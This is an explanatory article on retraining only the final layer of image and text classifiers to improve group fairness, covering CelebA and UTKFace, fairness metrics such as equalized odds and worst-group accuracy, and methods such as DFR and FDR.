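# Fine-tuning only the last layer for group fairness, and its cost in accuracy

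## The last layer of a network and the measures of group fairness

A classifier has group fairness if, by some chosen statistical measure such as the error rate, it performs alike for women and men, or for people of different races. Neural networks often lack it. Retraining a large network with fairness built into the objective takes a lot of computation. Retraining only the final layer takes less, and leaves nearly all of the network unchanged. This can be done on data in which every group is equally common, with a penalty on differences between groups, or with both. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

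A common test case is a network that labels the hair in a photograph of a celebrity's face as blond or not blond. The photographs come from CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 images with 40 annotated attributes. One of those attributes, sex, is the sensitive attribute, the demographic property across which researchers measure fairness. A "group" is one combination of hair label and sex, such as blond men, while a "demographic group" is everyone who shares a value of the sensitive attribute, such as all men. The two hair labels and two sexes therefore make four groups.

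Blond men are about 1% of the images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this task in the ordinary way. It labelled 94.8% of new photographs correctly on average, but only 41.1% in its worst group. Its accuracy on the training photographs was at least 99.9% in every group, so checking training accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

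The ordinary way is to choose the weights that minimise the average loss over the training examples (empirical risk minimisation, called standard training here). The average hides a weighting. If α_g is the share of group g in the data and L_g the average loss within it, standard training minimises

L = Σ_g α_g L_g.

For blond men α_g is 1,387 / 162,770, or 0.0085, so mislabelling all of them would lower a network's average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Signs of sex help a network guess hair colour, because about 94% of the blond people in CelebA are women. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) calls such an attribute spurious, meaning that it correlates with the label but is not causally related to it. Core features are those that bear on the label itself, in this case the look of the hair.

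### The head and the features

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, write the network as w ∘ Φ. The function Φ comprises every layer but the last and turns a photograph x into a list of numbers, the features Φ(x). The last layer w, or head, is a linear map from those features to one score per class:

z = WΦ(x) + b.

Their network is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, which produces 512 features. With two classes, the last layer has 512 × 2 weights in W and 2 biases in b, for a total of 1,026 parameters. The whole network has roughly 11 million, so the last layer holds about one in 11,000.

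The head has 1,026 parameters, but the network chooses "blond" whenever the blond score exceeds the other, so only the difference between the two scores matters. That difference depends on 512 weights and one bias. Retraining the head therefore moves a single flat boundary through a fixed set of points in 512 dimensions, and no head can give different labels to two photographs with identical features.

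Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, and it may update all the layers or only some. Freezing a layer means holding its weights fixed while others change. Last-layer retraining freezes Φ, discards the old head and fits a new one on the frozen features. Since Φ no longer changes, an engineer can compute each photograph's features once and store them, and fitting the new head is then close to ordinary logistic regression.

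The last layer's small size does not determine how retraining it will behave. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) compares last-layer retraining with two extremes. When a model has few parameters relative to the data, giving some examples more weight in the loss is the optimal correction. When it has enough parameters to separate the training classes perfectly, this weighting is ineffective at equalising performance across classes.

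### The two datasets

Mao and colleagues also use UTKFace, a collection of face images of people aged 0 to 116. The task is to label each person as young (35 or under) or older, and sex is again the sensitive attribute. The group sizes are as follows.

| Dataset and group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA, blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA, blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
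| CelebA, non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA, non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| UTKFace, young women | 4,931 | 1,643 | 1,644 |
| UTKFace, young men | 4,133 | 1,378 | 1,378 |
| UTKFace, older women | 1,858 | 619 | 619 |
| UTKFace, older men | 3,301 | 1,101 | 1,100 |

UTKFace is much less imbalanced than CelebA, since its rarest group, older women, makes up 13% of the training images. A group-balanced sample has equally many examples from each group, so the rarest group limits its size. For CelebA, Mao and colleagues pool the blond men from the training and validation sets, which gives 1,569 images per group and 6,276 in total. The same procedure gives 2,477 per group and 9,908 in total for UTKFace. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so the result on one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

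Both datasets are still used, but not always for the same task. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) divides UTKFace at age 40 instead of 35, and *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) uses CelebA to predict whether a person is smiling. Results on the same dataset may therefore not be comparable.

### Four measures that disagree

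Let y be the true label (1 for blond), ŷ the predicted label, and a the sensitive attribute (0 for women, 1 for men). The invented counts below describe a network tested on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, where blond men are again 1% of the total.

| Group | Photographs | Labelled blond | Labelled not blond | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blond women | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0.900 |
| Non-blond women | 800 | 40 | 760 | 0.950 |
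| Blond men | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.400 |
| Non-blond men | 980 | 48 | 932 | 0.951 |

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the network to give the label "blond" equally often to both sexes, whatever the truth:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1).

The network calls 220 of the women and 56 of the men blond, so the rates are 0.220 and 0.056 and the gap is 0.164. A flawless network would do worse on this measure, with a gap of 0.180, because 20% of these women and 2% of these men are blond. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make the general objection that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor when the outcome correlates with the attribute. They add that it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the rates match. Mao and colleagues leave demographic parity out of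 their experiments for similar reasons.

Hardt and his co-authors propose equalized odds instead, which compares only people with the same true label:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0, y) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1, y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1 these are true positive rates, the share of blond people whom the network labels blond. For y = 0 they are false positive rates, the share of non-blond people whom it wrongly labels blond. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between the sexes in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. Here the true positive rates are 0.900 and 0.400 and the false positive rates are 0.050 and 0.049, so the gap is 0.500. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

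Equalized odds and demographic parity conflict whenever the sexes differ in how often they are blond. Suppose the network has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f for both sexes. If a fraction r of one sex is blond, the network labels a fraction f + r(t − f) of that sex blond. When r differs between the sexes, these fractions are equal only if t = f, in which case the label carries no information about hair color. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) therefore defines each criterion with a tolerance, so that a classifier passes if its gap between groups is no larger than a chosen value.

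Accuracy equality compares total error rates:

P(ŷ ≠ y | a = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | a = 1).

The invented network makes 60 errors among the women (20 + 40) and 60 among the men (12 + 48). The gap is zero, although the network misclassifies most of the blond men. There are so few blond men that their 12 errors add little to the men's total.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four figures in the last column of the table:

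min over y and a of P(ŷ = y | y, a).

Here it is 0.400. Mao and colleagues call the aim of raising it max-min fairness.

A bad repair affects a gap and a minimum differently. Suppose an engineer alters the invented network so that it mislabels another 100 blond women but labels the men as before. The next table compares the original network with this altered one and a perfect one.

| Measure | Original | Altered | Perfect |
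|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Demographic-parity gap | 0.164 | 0.064 | 0.180 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Accuracy-equality gap | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.940 | 0.890 | 1 |

The equalized-odds gap nearly disappears, but no man is better off. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Worst-group accuracy does not change, which is a good reason to report it alongside any gap.

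### Which accuracy a paper reports

How much accuracy a repair loses depends on how accuracy is measured. Overall accuracy is the share of all test photographs that the network labels correctly, 0.940 in the invented example. This measure makes a network look better than it is when one class is rare. For example, a network that labeled nobody blond would score 86.7% on the CelebA test set.

Class-balanced accuracy is the average of the share correct among blond people and the share correct among everyone else. The useless network just described would score 50%. In the invented example the shares are 188/220 and 1,692/1,780, which average 0.903. Sulaiman and Roy (2023) report this measure in *The Fairness Stitch*. It gives equal weight to the two hair classes but not to the four groups, so blond men still have little effect on the score because they are few compared with blond women.

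Weighted accuracy is usually an average of the accuracies within each group, with chosen weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, weight each group by its share of the training data. They follow Sagawa and colleagues, who needed the correction for Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its test set has far more of the unusual pairings of bird and background than its training set, so a plain average would reflect a different mix of groups. On a test set with equally many photographs from each group, the invented network's plain average would be 0.800, and weighting by the original shares would bring it back to 0.940.

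Mao and colleagues also report a "weighted accuracy" but give no formula for it, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the balanced accuracies that Sulaiman and Roy report. Both papers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen blond person receives a higher "blond" score than a randomly chosen non-blond person. The AUC does not depend on the classification threshold.

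### Where a repair can intervene

Engineers can reduce differences between groups in three ways. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by reweighting examples. In-processing changes the training procedure, often by adding a fairness penalty, a term in the loss that grows with a measured difference between groups. Post-processing changes a finished model's outputs or thresholds without changing its weights. All three normally need the sensitive attribute for some examples during development, if only to measure the difference.

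At prediction time, a network repaired through its data or its training needs only the photograph. The post-processing rule of Hardt and colleagues takes the model's score and the person's sensitive attribute, so that it can, for instance, apply a lower threshold to men. Whoever runs it must know the sex of each person photographed. Mao and colleagues list not needing this information as an advantage of in-processing, but some post-processing methods do not need it either. Xian and Zhao also treat the "attribute-blind" case, in which a second model estimates group membership from the input. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) corrects the original score by adding a learned term that depends only on the input.

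Last-layer retraining doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Balancing the data is pre-processing and adding the penalty is in-processing, but the method starts from a trained model. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, proposed a fourth category, intra-processing, for methods that take a trained model and a dataset and return a model with new weights. Last-layer retraining meets that definition. The new head needs no sensitive attribute at prediction time. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds that worst-group accuracy after retraining correlates strongly with how much better balanced the retraining data are than the original training data.

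The main dispute depends on whether correcting only the last layer counts as in-processing or post-processing. Mao and colleagues present their method, fair deep feature reweighting (FDR), as in-processing. They retrain the last layer on group-balanced data with a fairness penalty, and report that this makes the network fairer while avoiding the overfitting that such penalties can cause in whole networks. Sulaiman and Roy respond that correcting only the last layer resembles post-processing. They freeze the original last layer, train a new linear layer inserted just before it, and report a better balance between fairness and accuracy.

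## Checking whether the frozen features can support a fair classifier

Every last-layer method relies on the premise that standard training teaches a network core features as well as spurious ones, and that the bias comes from the weights the head gives them. If this holds for a given network, a new head can remove much of the bias. It can't do so if the core features are missing or merged with the spurious ones, however well balanced the data. An engineer can check which case applies before attempting a repair.

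### Two invented networks

Suppose a network turns each CelebA photograph into two features. The hair feature h averages +1 for blond people and −1 for everyone else, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.7. The sex feature s is +1 for women and −1 for men, without noise. The log odds that a person is blond are then

2h / 0.7² + log(blond people / non-blond people of that sex).

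In the CelebA training set the second term is log(22,880 / 71,629) = −1.14 for women and log(1,387 / 66,874) = −3.88 for men. Given enough data, standard training settles on the head that reproduces these log odds:

z = 4.08h + 1.37s − 2.51.

The network predicts "blond" when z is above zero, which requires a hair feature above 0.28 for a woman and above 0.95 for a man. In group-balanced data the second term is zero for both sexes, so the best head is z = 4.08h, and the threshold is zero for everyone. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution.

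| Group | Head from standard training | Head from balanced data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blond women | 0.848 | 0.923 |
| Blond men | 0.529 | 0.923 |
| Non-blond women | 0.966 | 0.923 |
| Non-blond men | 0.997 | 0.923 |
| Average over the training set | 0.959 | 0.923 |

The features are the same in both columns. The new head removes the bias completely, at some cost in average accuracy.

Now suppose the network produces only one feature, u = h + s. Leaving the noise aside, blond women have u = 2 and non-blond men have u = −2, but blond men and non-blond women both have u = 0. The head has to give these last two groups the same label, so it gets every non-blond woman wrong if that label is "blond" and every blond man wrong if it is "not blond". Balanced data and a fairness penalty can't separate these groups, because they only change the head.

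A mixed feature does less harm when another feature carries only the spurious signal, s. If the network produces both u = h + s and v = s, a head can compute u − v and recover h exactly. The test is therefore whether a single linear rule over all the features can separate the labels for both sexes, which examining the features one at a time can't show.

### Evidence that standard training learns core features

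Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the ResNet-18, on versions of Waterbirds. They started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When 95% of the training birds appeared on their usual background, the network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. The same network, with its head unchanged, reached 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. When every training bird matched its background, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, and accuracy on grey backgrounds was 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the background had barely interfered with learning about birds.

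Removing the spurious part of an image is an imperfect test, however, because a network may react to the blank that remains. Kirichenko and colleagues point this out in an experiment on small networks without pretraining. Each image had an easy picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, above a harder one of another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. The lower picture determined the label, and the upper one agreed with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. A blank upper half looks more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels.

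They therefore left the images intact, fitted a new linear classifier on the frozen features with balanced data, and measured its worst-group accuracy. At 95% and 99% agreement, the classifier nearly matched a network trained on the lower halves alone. At 100%, it still did well on digits and clothing, even though the original network had zero worst-group accuracy. It did not recover the vehicles, which were much harder to learn than the digits above them. Frozen features can therefore fail to support a fair classifier when the spurious feature is far easier to learn than the core feature and the training data contain no exceptions.

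Mao and colleagues ran a similar test on CelebA. They trained a ResNet-18 on the original photographs, then cut the hair out of 29,300 training images and placed it on a plain grey background. They fitted a new head on 107 of these hair-only images from each group, 428 in all, and tested it on the other 28,872. The original network had a worst-group accuracy of 0.268 and a mean accuracy of 0.946 on ordinary test photographs. With the new head on the same features, worst-group accuracy was 0.863 and mean accuracy was 0.878 on the hair-only images. A network trained on a balanced sample of CelebA did slightly worse on the hair-only images, with a worst-group accuracy of 0.827. The original network had evidently learned to detect hair colour despite its imbalanced training data.

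The rise from 0.268 to 0.863 overstates what a new head can do, because the images changed along with the head. Removing the face and background also removed much of the evidence of a person's sex. The invented network with the single feature u = h + s would pass this test, because without a face s is the same for everyone and u varies only with hair. It would still fail on whole photographs. The hair also came from photographs on which the network had trained, and Mao and colleagues did not include an untrained network for comparison, which might also have done well because the average colour of a patch of hair is easy to read. The test shows that the features respond to hair colour, but a test on whole photographs is needed to show whether a head can separate that response from the response to a face.

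Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, ran such a test on four image datasets and two text datasets. They compared standard training with methods that account for groups or classes when training the whole network. One was Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they fitted a new head to each network on balanced held-out data, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. With new heads, none of the special methods beat standard training by more than one or two points on any dataset. Refitting the head also did not improve the best group DRO networks. Their advantage had come mostly from a better head, as the premise predicts.

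The quality of the features depended heavily on the choice of network and its pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on CelebA and found that worst-group accuracy after the last layer was retrained rose roughly linearly with ordinary accuracy. The best network, a large ConvNext pretrained on ImageNet-22k (an extended version of ImageNet), reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy. On their chest X-ray dataset, however, retraining the last layer often brought little improvement, and they suggest that the original last layers already weighted the features correctly.

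For text, most of this evidence comes from BERT, a language model released in 2018. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic group. Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 55.6% to 70.1% by training a new last layer. Group DRO, which trains every layer, reached 69.9%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, three points below group DRO.

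*Freeze then Train* (2022) also gives a theoretical account of when the premise should fail. In its analysis, standard training learns the core features only if their irreducible noise is much smaller than that of the spurious features. When the core features are noisier, further standard training makes the learned features worse for a new head.

### Neurons that respond to both signals

In experiments described in *Complexity Matters* (2024), core and spurious features occupied largely separate parts of the last layer, and retraining worked by reducing reliance on the spurious part. The results on medical images are less clear. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, 46% of the benign images show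 a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant images do. To retrain the last layer on balanced data, the researchers had to paste patches onto malignant images.

Worst-group accuracy rose by about 21 points, but Le and colleagues asked whether the new head still used the patches. On average, 96% of its weights were exactly zero, compared with 65% for Waterbirds. They take this as a sign that retraining discards irrelevant features, but the fitting method probably accounts for some of the zeros. They used the settings of Kirichenko and colleagues, which include a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and 240 validation images are too few to fit weights for many of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features. So a zero weight is weak evidence that a feature was spurious.

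They then mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons, each of which supplies one feature. Some neurons with zero weight responded to patches or image borders and hardly at all to the lesion. Among those with large weights, some responded only to the lesion, even when a patch was present. Others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch instead when there was one, and the new head kept some of these neurons.

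This is a good reason to doubt that retraining removed every spurious influence, but it does not show how much remained. Le and colleagues did not switch off the mixed neurons to see which predictions changed, and the head may have used other neurons to cancel part of the mixed neurons' response, as in u − v. They also warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that results on one skin dataset may not carry over to others.

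Park and Byun (2024), in *Fair-VPT*, trace unfairness to the pretrained network itself. They used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and froze it after pretraining on about 21,000 ImageNet categories. In visual prompt tuning, the engineer trains only a head and a few extra inputs, called prompts. The task was to predict whether CelebA annotators had marked a face as attractive, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They report equalized odds as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, whereas Mao and colleagues report the larger gap.

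| What Park and Byun trained | Accuracy (%) | Equalized-odds figure (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (nearest class mean) | 69.4 | 82.3 |
| Prompts only (nearest class mean) | 76.1 | 47.4 |
| Linear head only | 78.4 | 41.6 |
| Prompts and linear head | 81.7 | 32.1 |
| Fair-VPT | 78.6 | 12.0 |

A nearest-class-mean classifier has no trained head. It assigns a photograph to the class whose average features are closest. Because it did worst on the untouched transformer, Park and Byun conclude that biased information from pretraining is the main cause. But most of the faces marked attractive are women, so the two class averages differ in sex as well as in whatever else the annotators saw, and this classifier cannot give sex less weight. An ordinary linear head on the same frozen features cut the figure from 82.3 to 41.6. Park and Byun did not fit a head on group-balanced data, which would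 test the premise. Their results show that the frozen features carry a strong signal of sex, which is compatible with the premise as long as a head can separate that signal from the core features.

Some of the bias seems to be located in specific parts of the network. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examines CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on the task of recognising people's professions. Switching off four attention heads (components inside a transformer layer, unrelated to the classification head) lowered a measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy by 0.42%. Most of the gender bias remained, and the same procedure had weaker and less consistent effects on age bias.

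### Tests on current medical models

*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) offers a way to tell a badly weighted head from features that mix disease with age or sex. The study tested six foundation models (large networks pretrained for general use) on eye photographs and chest X-rays. Sharma fitted a linear disease classifier on each model's frozen features, removed the directions that encode age and sex, refitted the classifier, and measured the drop in AUC. A drop can mean that the classifier had used age as a shortcut, or that the disease changes an image in the same way as ageing does, so that removing age also removes evidence of disease. Sharma calls the second case an overlap.

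To distinguish a shortcut from an overlap, Sharma repeated the procedure on pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Neither age nor sex predicts disease in such pairs, so a classifier gains nothing by using them as a shortcut, and removing them should lower the AUC only if there is an overlap. On all patients, removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and task, by up to 0.09. After matching, no drop exceeded 0.005, the smallest that the test can reliably detect. The smallest dataset, PAPILA, had only 79 pairs, which Sharma could match only on age. Classifiers fitted to these pairs still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so the features contained evidence of glaucoma independent of age.

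Sharma also found mixing of the kind that Le and colleagues describe. After rewriting the features of one eye model as a larger set of units, of which only a few are active at once, Sharma listed the 20 units most predictive of glaucoma. Seven of them were also among the 20 most predictive of being 60 or over, when at most 0.3 would be expected by chance. The matched test nevertheless detected no overlap in that model. A separate experiment may explain this result. When Sharma shifted the features of diseased patients in the direction of greater age, the classifier rebuilt much of the erased signal from other, correlated directions. Mixed units are therefore a reason to test the whole set of features, but they do not prove that a new head will fail.

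A sensitive attribute can also be easy to predict from the features yet have little effect on the classifier's predictions. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) predicted patients' sex from frozen features with an AUC of 0.942. Removing the linear trace of sex lowered the AUC for chest findings by less than 0.001. Removing the linear traces of heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered it by 0.026, but the differences in AUC between the sexes and between age groups did not narrow.

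Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, had more success with a similar step on another X-ray dataset. They removed the linear traces of sex, race and age from frozen features and trained small nonlinear heads on the remainder. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier calls sick patients healthy. The gap in this rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with one model and from 0.136 to 0.101 with another, while AUC dropped by 0.01 to 0.02. The difference in measures may explain part of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues, because raising the scores of an entire age group changes its error rate at a fixed threshold but does not change its AUC. In the second model, a nonlinear classifier could still recover sex almost perfectly after the removal, so a gap can shrink even when the features still encode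 a sensitive attribute.

Training the earlier layers on the target data does not reliably produce better features. When Sharma fine-tuned part of an eye model on PAPILA, the AUC stayed the same, but the correlation between glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) reports only weak evidence that fine-tuning CLIP on medical data makes its image features fairer. Fine-tuning BLIP-2, another image-text model, worsened the fairness measures overall.

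Features from the last layer before the head may also lack information that earlier layers hold. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) fits a separate linear classifier to each of the 12 layers of DINOv2, a widely used vision model. For 18% to 76% of the images that the last layer's classifier got wrong, depending on the dataset, at least one earlier layer's classifier was right. These figures are upper limits on what an engineer could recover, because nobody knows in advance which layer to trust for a given image, and some of the 11 earlier classifiers will be right by luck.

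### A small gap does not mean good features

Mao and colleagues also tried their method on features that had never been trained for the task. They froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted new heads to predict hair colour in CelebA and age in UTKFace. In the table, "ordinary" means a head fitted on the imbalanced validation data, and FDR is their method, which uses balanced data and a fairness penalty.

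| Dataset | Source of the features | Head | Weighted accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| UTKFace | ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.695 | 0.185 |
| UTKFace | ImageNet | FDR | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| UTKFace | UTKFace | FDR | 0.781 | 0.026 |
| CelebA | ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.871 | 0.412 |
| CelebA | ImageNet | FDR | 0.841 | 0.062 |
| CelebA | CelebA | FDR | 0.892 | 0.107 |

Frozen features limit how far a repair can narrow the gap and, separately, how accurate the classifier can be afterwards. On UTKFace, the ImageNet features allowed nearly as small a gap as the task-trained ones, but accuracy was about ten points lower. On CelebA, the gap was smaller than with the task-trained features, and accuracy was about five points lower. FDR lost little accuracy compared with other heads on the same features, which is why Mao and colleagues present the transfer results as a success, but the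 ordinary head on UTKFace already had a poor accuracy of 0.695.

An equalized-odds gap close to zero is not evidence that the features suit the task, because poor features make a small gap easy to achieve. A classifier that labelled everyone in the UTKFace test set "young" would have a gap of zero and an accuracy of 63.7%.

General-purpose features lose less accuracy when their pretraining closely resembles the task. Izmailov and colleagues fitted balanced heads on a large ConvNext pretrained on ImageNet-22k. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94% without training the features on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it, since many of the bird species are ImageNet-22k categories. On CelebA, their best result was 88.3% without training the features on CelebA and 92.2% with it.

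### Running the check

The check needs held-out data with group labels, and it should use whole images, because cut-outs can make mixed features look separate. The engineer fits a regularised linear head on the same number of examples from each group, then records each group's accuracy on data not used for fitting. The accuracy gap between groups or the average accuracy is not enough at this stage, as UTKFace illustrates.

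The accuracy of a new head on frozen features is hard to interpret without a reference, such as a network trained in all its layers with group DRO and tested on the same images. A network trained from scratch on a small balanced sample is a weaker reference because it has seen much less data. On Waterbirds, a new head scored 91.1% on features from standard training and 90% on features from group DRO, so there was no sign that better features were available.

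If the new head performs much worse than the reference in every group, the features lack information about the task, as the ImageNet features did for age. If it performs worse in only one group, the network has probably either mixed the core and spurious signals for that group or never learned the core feature for it. Fitting a small nonlinear head on the same features helps distinguish these explanations. If the nonlinear head matches the reference on new data, the features contain the information but a linear head can't extract it.

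A nonlinear head can weaken privacy without improving accuracy. On one set of chest X-ray features, Askari and Golnari found that it was no more accurate than a linear head on new patients, but made it much easier to tell which patients had been in the training data. An attack that tried to identify those patients had an AUC of 0.907 with the nonlinear head and 0.694 with the linear head.

The size of the smallest group limits how precise the check can be. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men. At an accuracy near 0.85, the 95% margin of error for that group is about five percentage points either way, so a shortfall of two or three points against the reference could easily be chance.

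## Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data

When the frozen features pass this check, the simplest repair is to fit a new head on data in which every group is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting (DFR) and carry it out as follows.

1. Train the whole network on the imbalanced training set in the ordinary way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head, freeze the other layers, and compute the features of a held-out set that has group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation set.
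3. Split the held-out set in half. From the first half, take every example in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Rescale each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one. Then fit a logistic regression with weights w that minimise ‖w‖₁ + C Σ_i ℓ_i, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ℓ_i is the loss on example i.
5. Repeat step 4 for seven values of C between 0.01 and 1, and keep the value with the highest worst-group accuracy on the second half.
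6. With that C, fit ten heads on ten different balanced samples from the full held-out set, and average their weights.

The penalty ‖w‖₁ sets more weights to exactly zero when C is small. This matters because a ResNet-50 has more features than the balanced sample has images (only about 500 for Waterbirds). Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging heads also helps, since each is trained on a different draw from the larger groups. On CelebA, a single head reached about 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

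On CelebA, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, while weighted accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

### Why the data should be held out

An engineer could draw the balanced sample from the training set instead, which is usually larger. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this and got worse results on all four of their datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

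| Data for the new head | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original head) | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Balanced sample of the training set | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Balanced sample of held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Balanced sample of the training set, with minority groups left out of step 1 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

The amount of data can't explain the difference on CelebA. Retraining on held-out data produced a better head with less than a seventh as many examples per group, since the validation set has 182 blond men and the training set has 1,387.

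The likely cause is that the network has already fitted the training photographs, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did in every group. Its features for a blond man in the training set therefore clearly indicate "blond", but its features for a new blond man often do not. This means that a last layer retrained on the training photographs is fitted to easier examples than those it will later have to classify.

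The experiment in the last row of the table tests this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training set before training the features, then put them back to fit the head. On CelebA this gave 89.0%, slightly better than fitting the head on the validation data, even though the features came from a network trained without any blond men. It made little difference on Waterbirds. The CelebA result suggests that the balanced sample Mao and colleagues used for that dataset is less than ideal, because 1,387 of its 1,569 blond men come from the training set.

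### Subsampling, upsampling and upweighting

Step 3 balances the groups by subsampling, which keeps only 728 of the 19,867 photographs in the CelebA validation set. Upsampling keeps all the photographs but draws from each group equally often, so each blond man appears about 27 times in 19,867 draws. Upweighting also keeps them all, and weights each example's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A blond man then counts 47 times as much as a non-blond woman.

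Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, but subsampling can behave very differently from both. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained whole networks with each of the three methods, balancing classes instead of groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting from repeated training on the few minority examples. Stopping early appeared to prevent it.

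Subsampling by class has a different weakness, in that it can shrink groups that are already small. Waterbirds has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so equalising the classes removes about 70% of the landbirds. This cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Subsampling by group, in contrast, removes nothing from the smallest group.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues compared subsampling, upsampling and upweighting for DFR. On CelebA, subsampling gave consistently higher worst-group accuracy than the other two, regardless of how they had trained the features. A head with thousands of weights can often fit a small held-out set perfectly, and Stromberg and colleagues found weighting ineffective in that case. An engineer who prefers to keep all the data should therefore regularise the head or stop its training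 early.

### Balancing only by class

Group labels can be expensive or sensitive, whereas class labels are already available. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much of the benefit remains when balancing only the classes. They refitted the last layer on half the validation set, drawing each class equally often. The table again gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

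| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-balanced training of the whole network | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| New head, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| New head, balanced by class | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| New head, balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

LaBonte and colleagues' CivilComments figures are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, because the former used four groups and the latter used 16 overlapping ones. Balancing by class was about as good as balancing by group on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but 13 points worse on CelebA. It changed nothing on MultiNLI, whose classes are equal in size. Waterbirds is the only dataset where retraining the last layer on an unbalanced sample beat class-balanced training of the whole network. The Waterbirds validation set has equally many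 land and water backgrounds within each class, so the sample was much better balanced than the training data.

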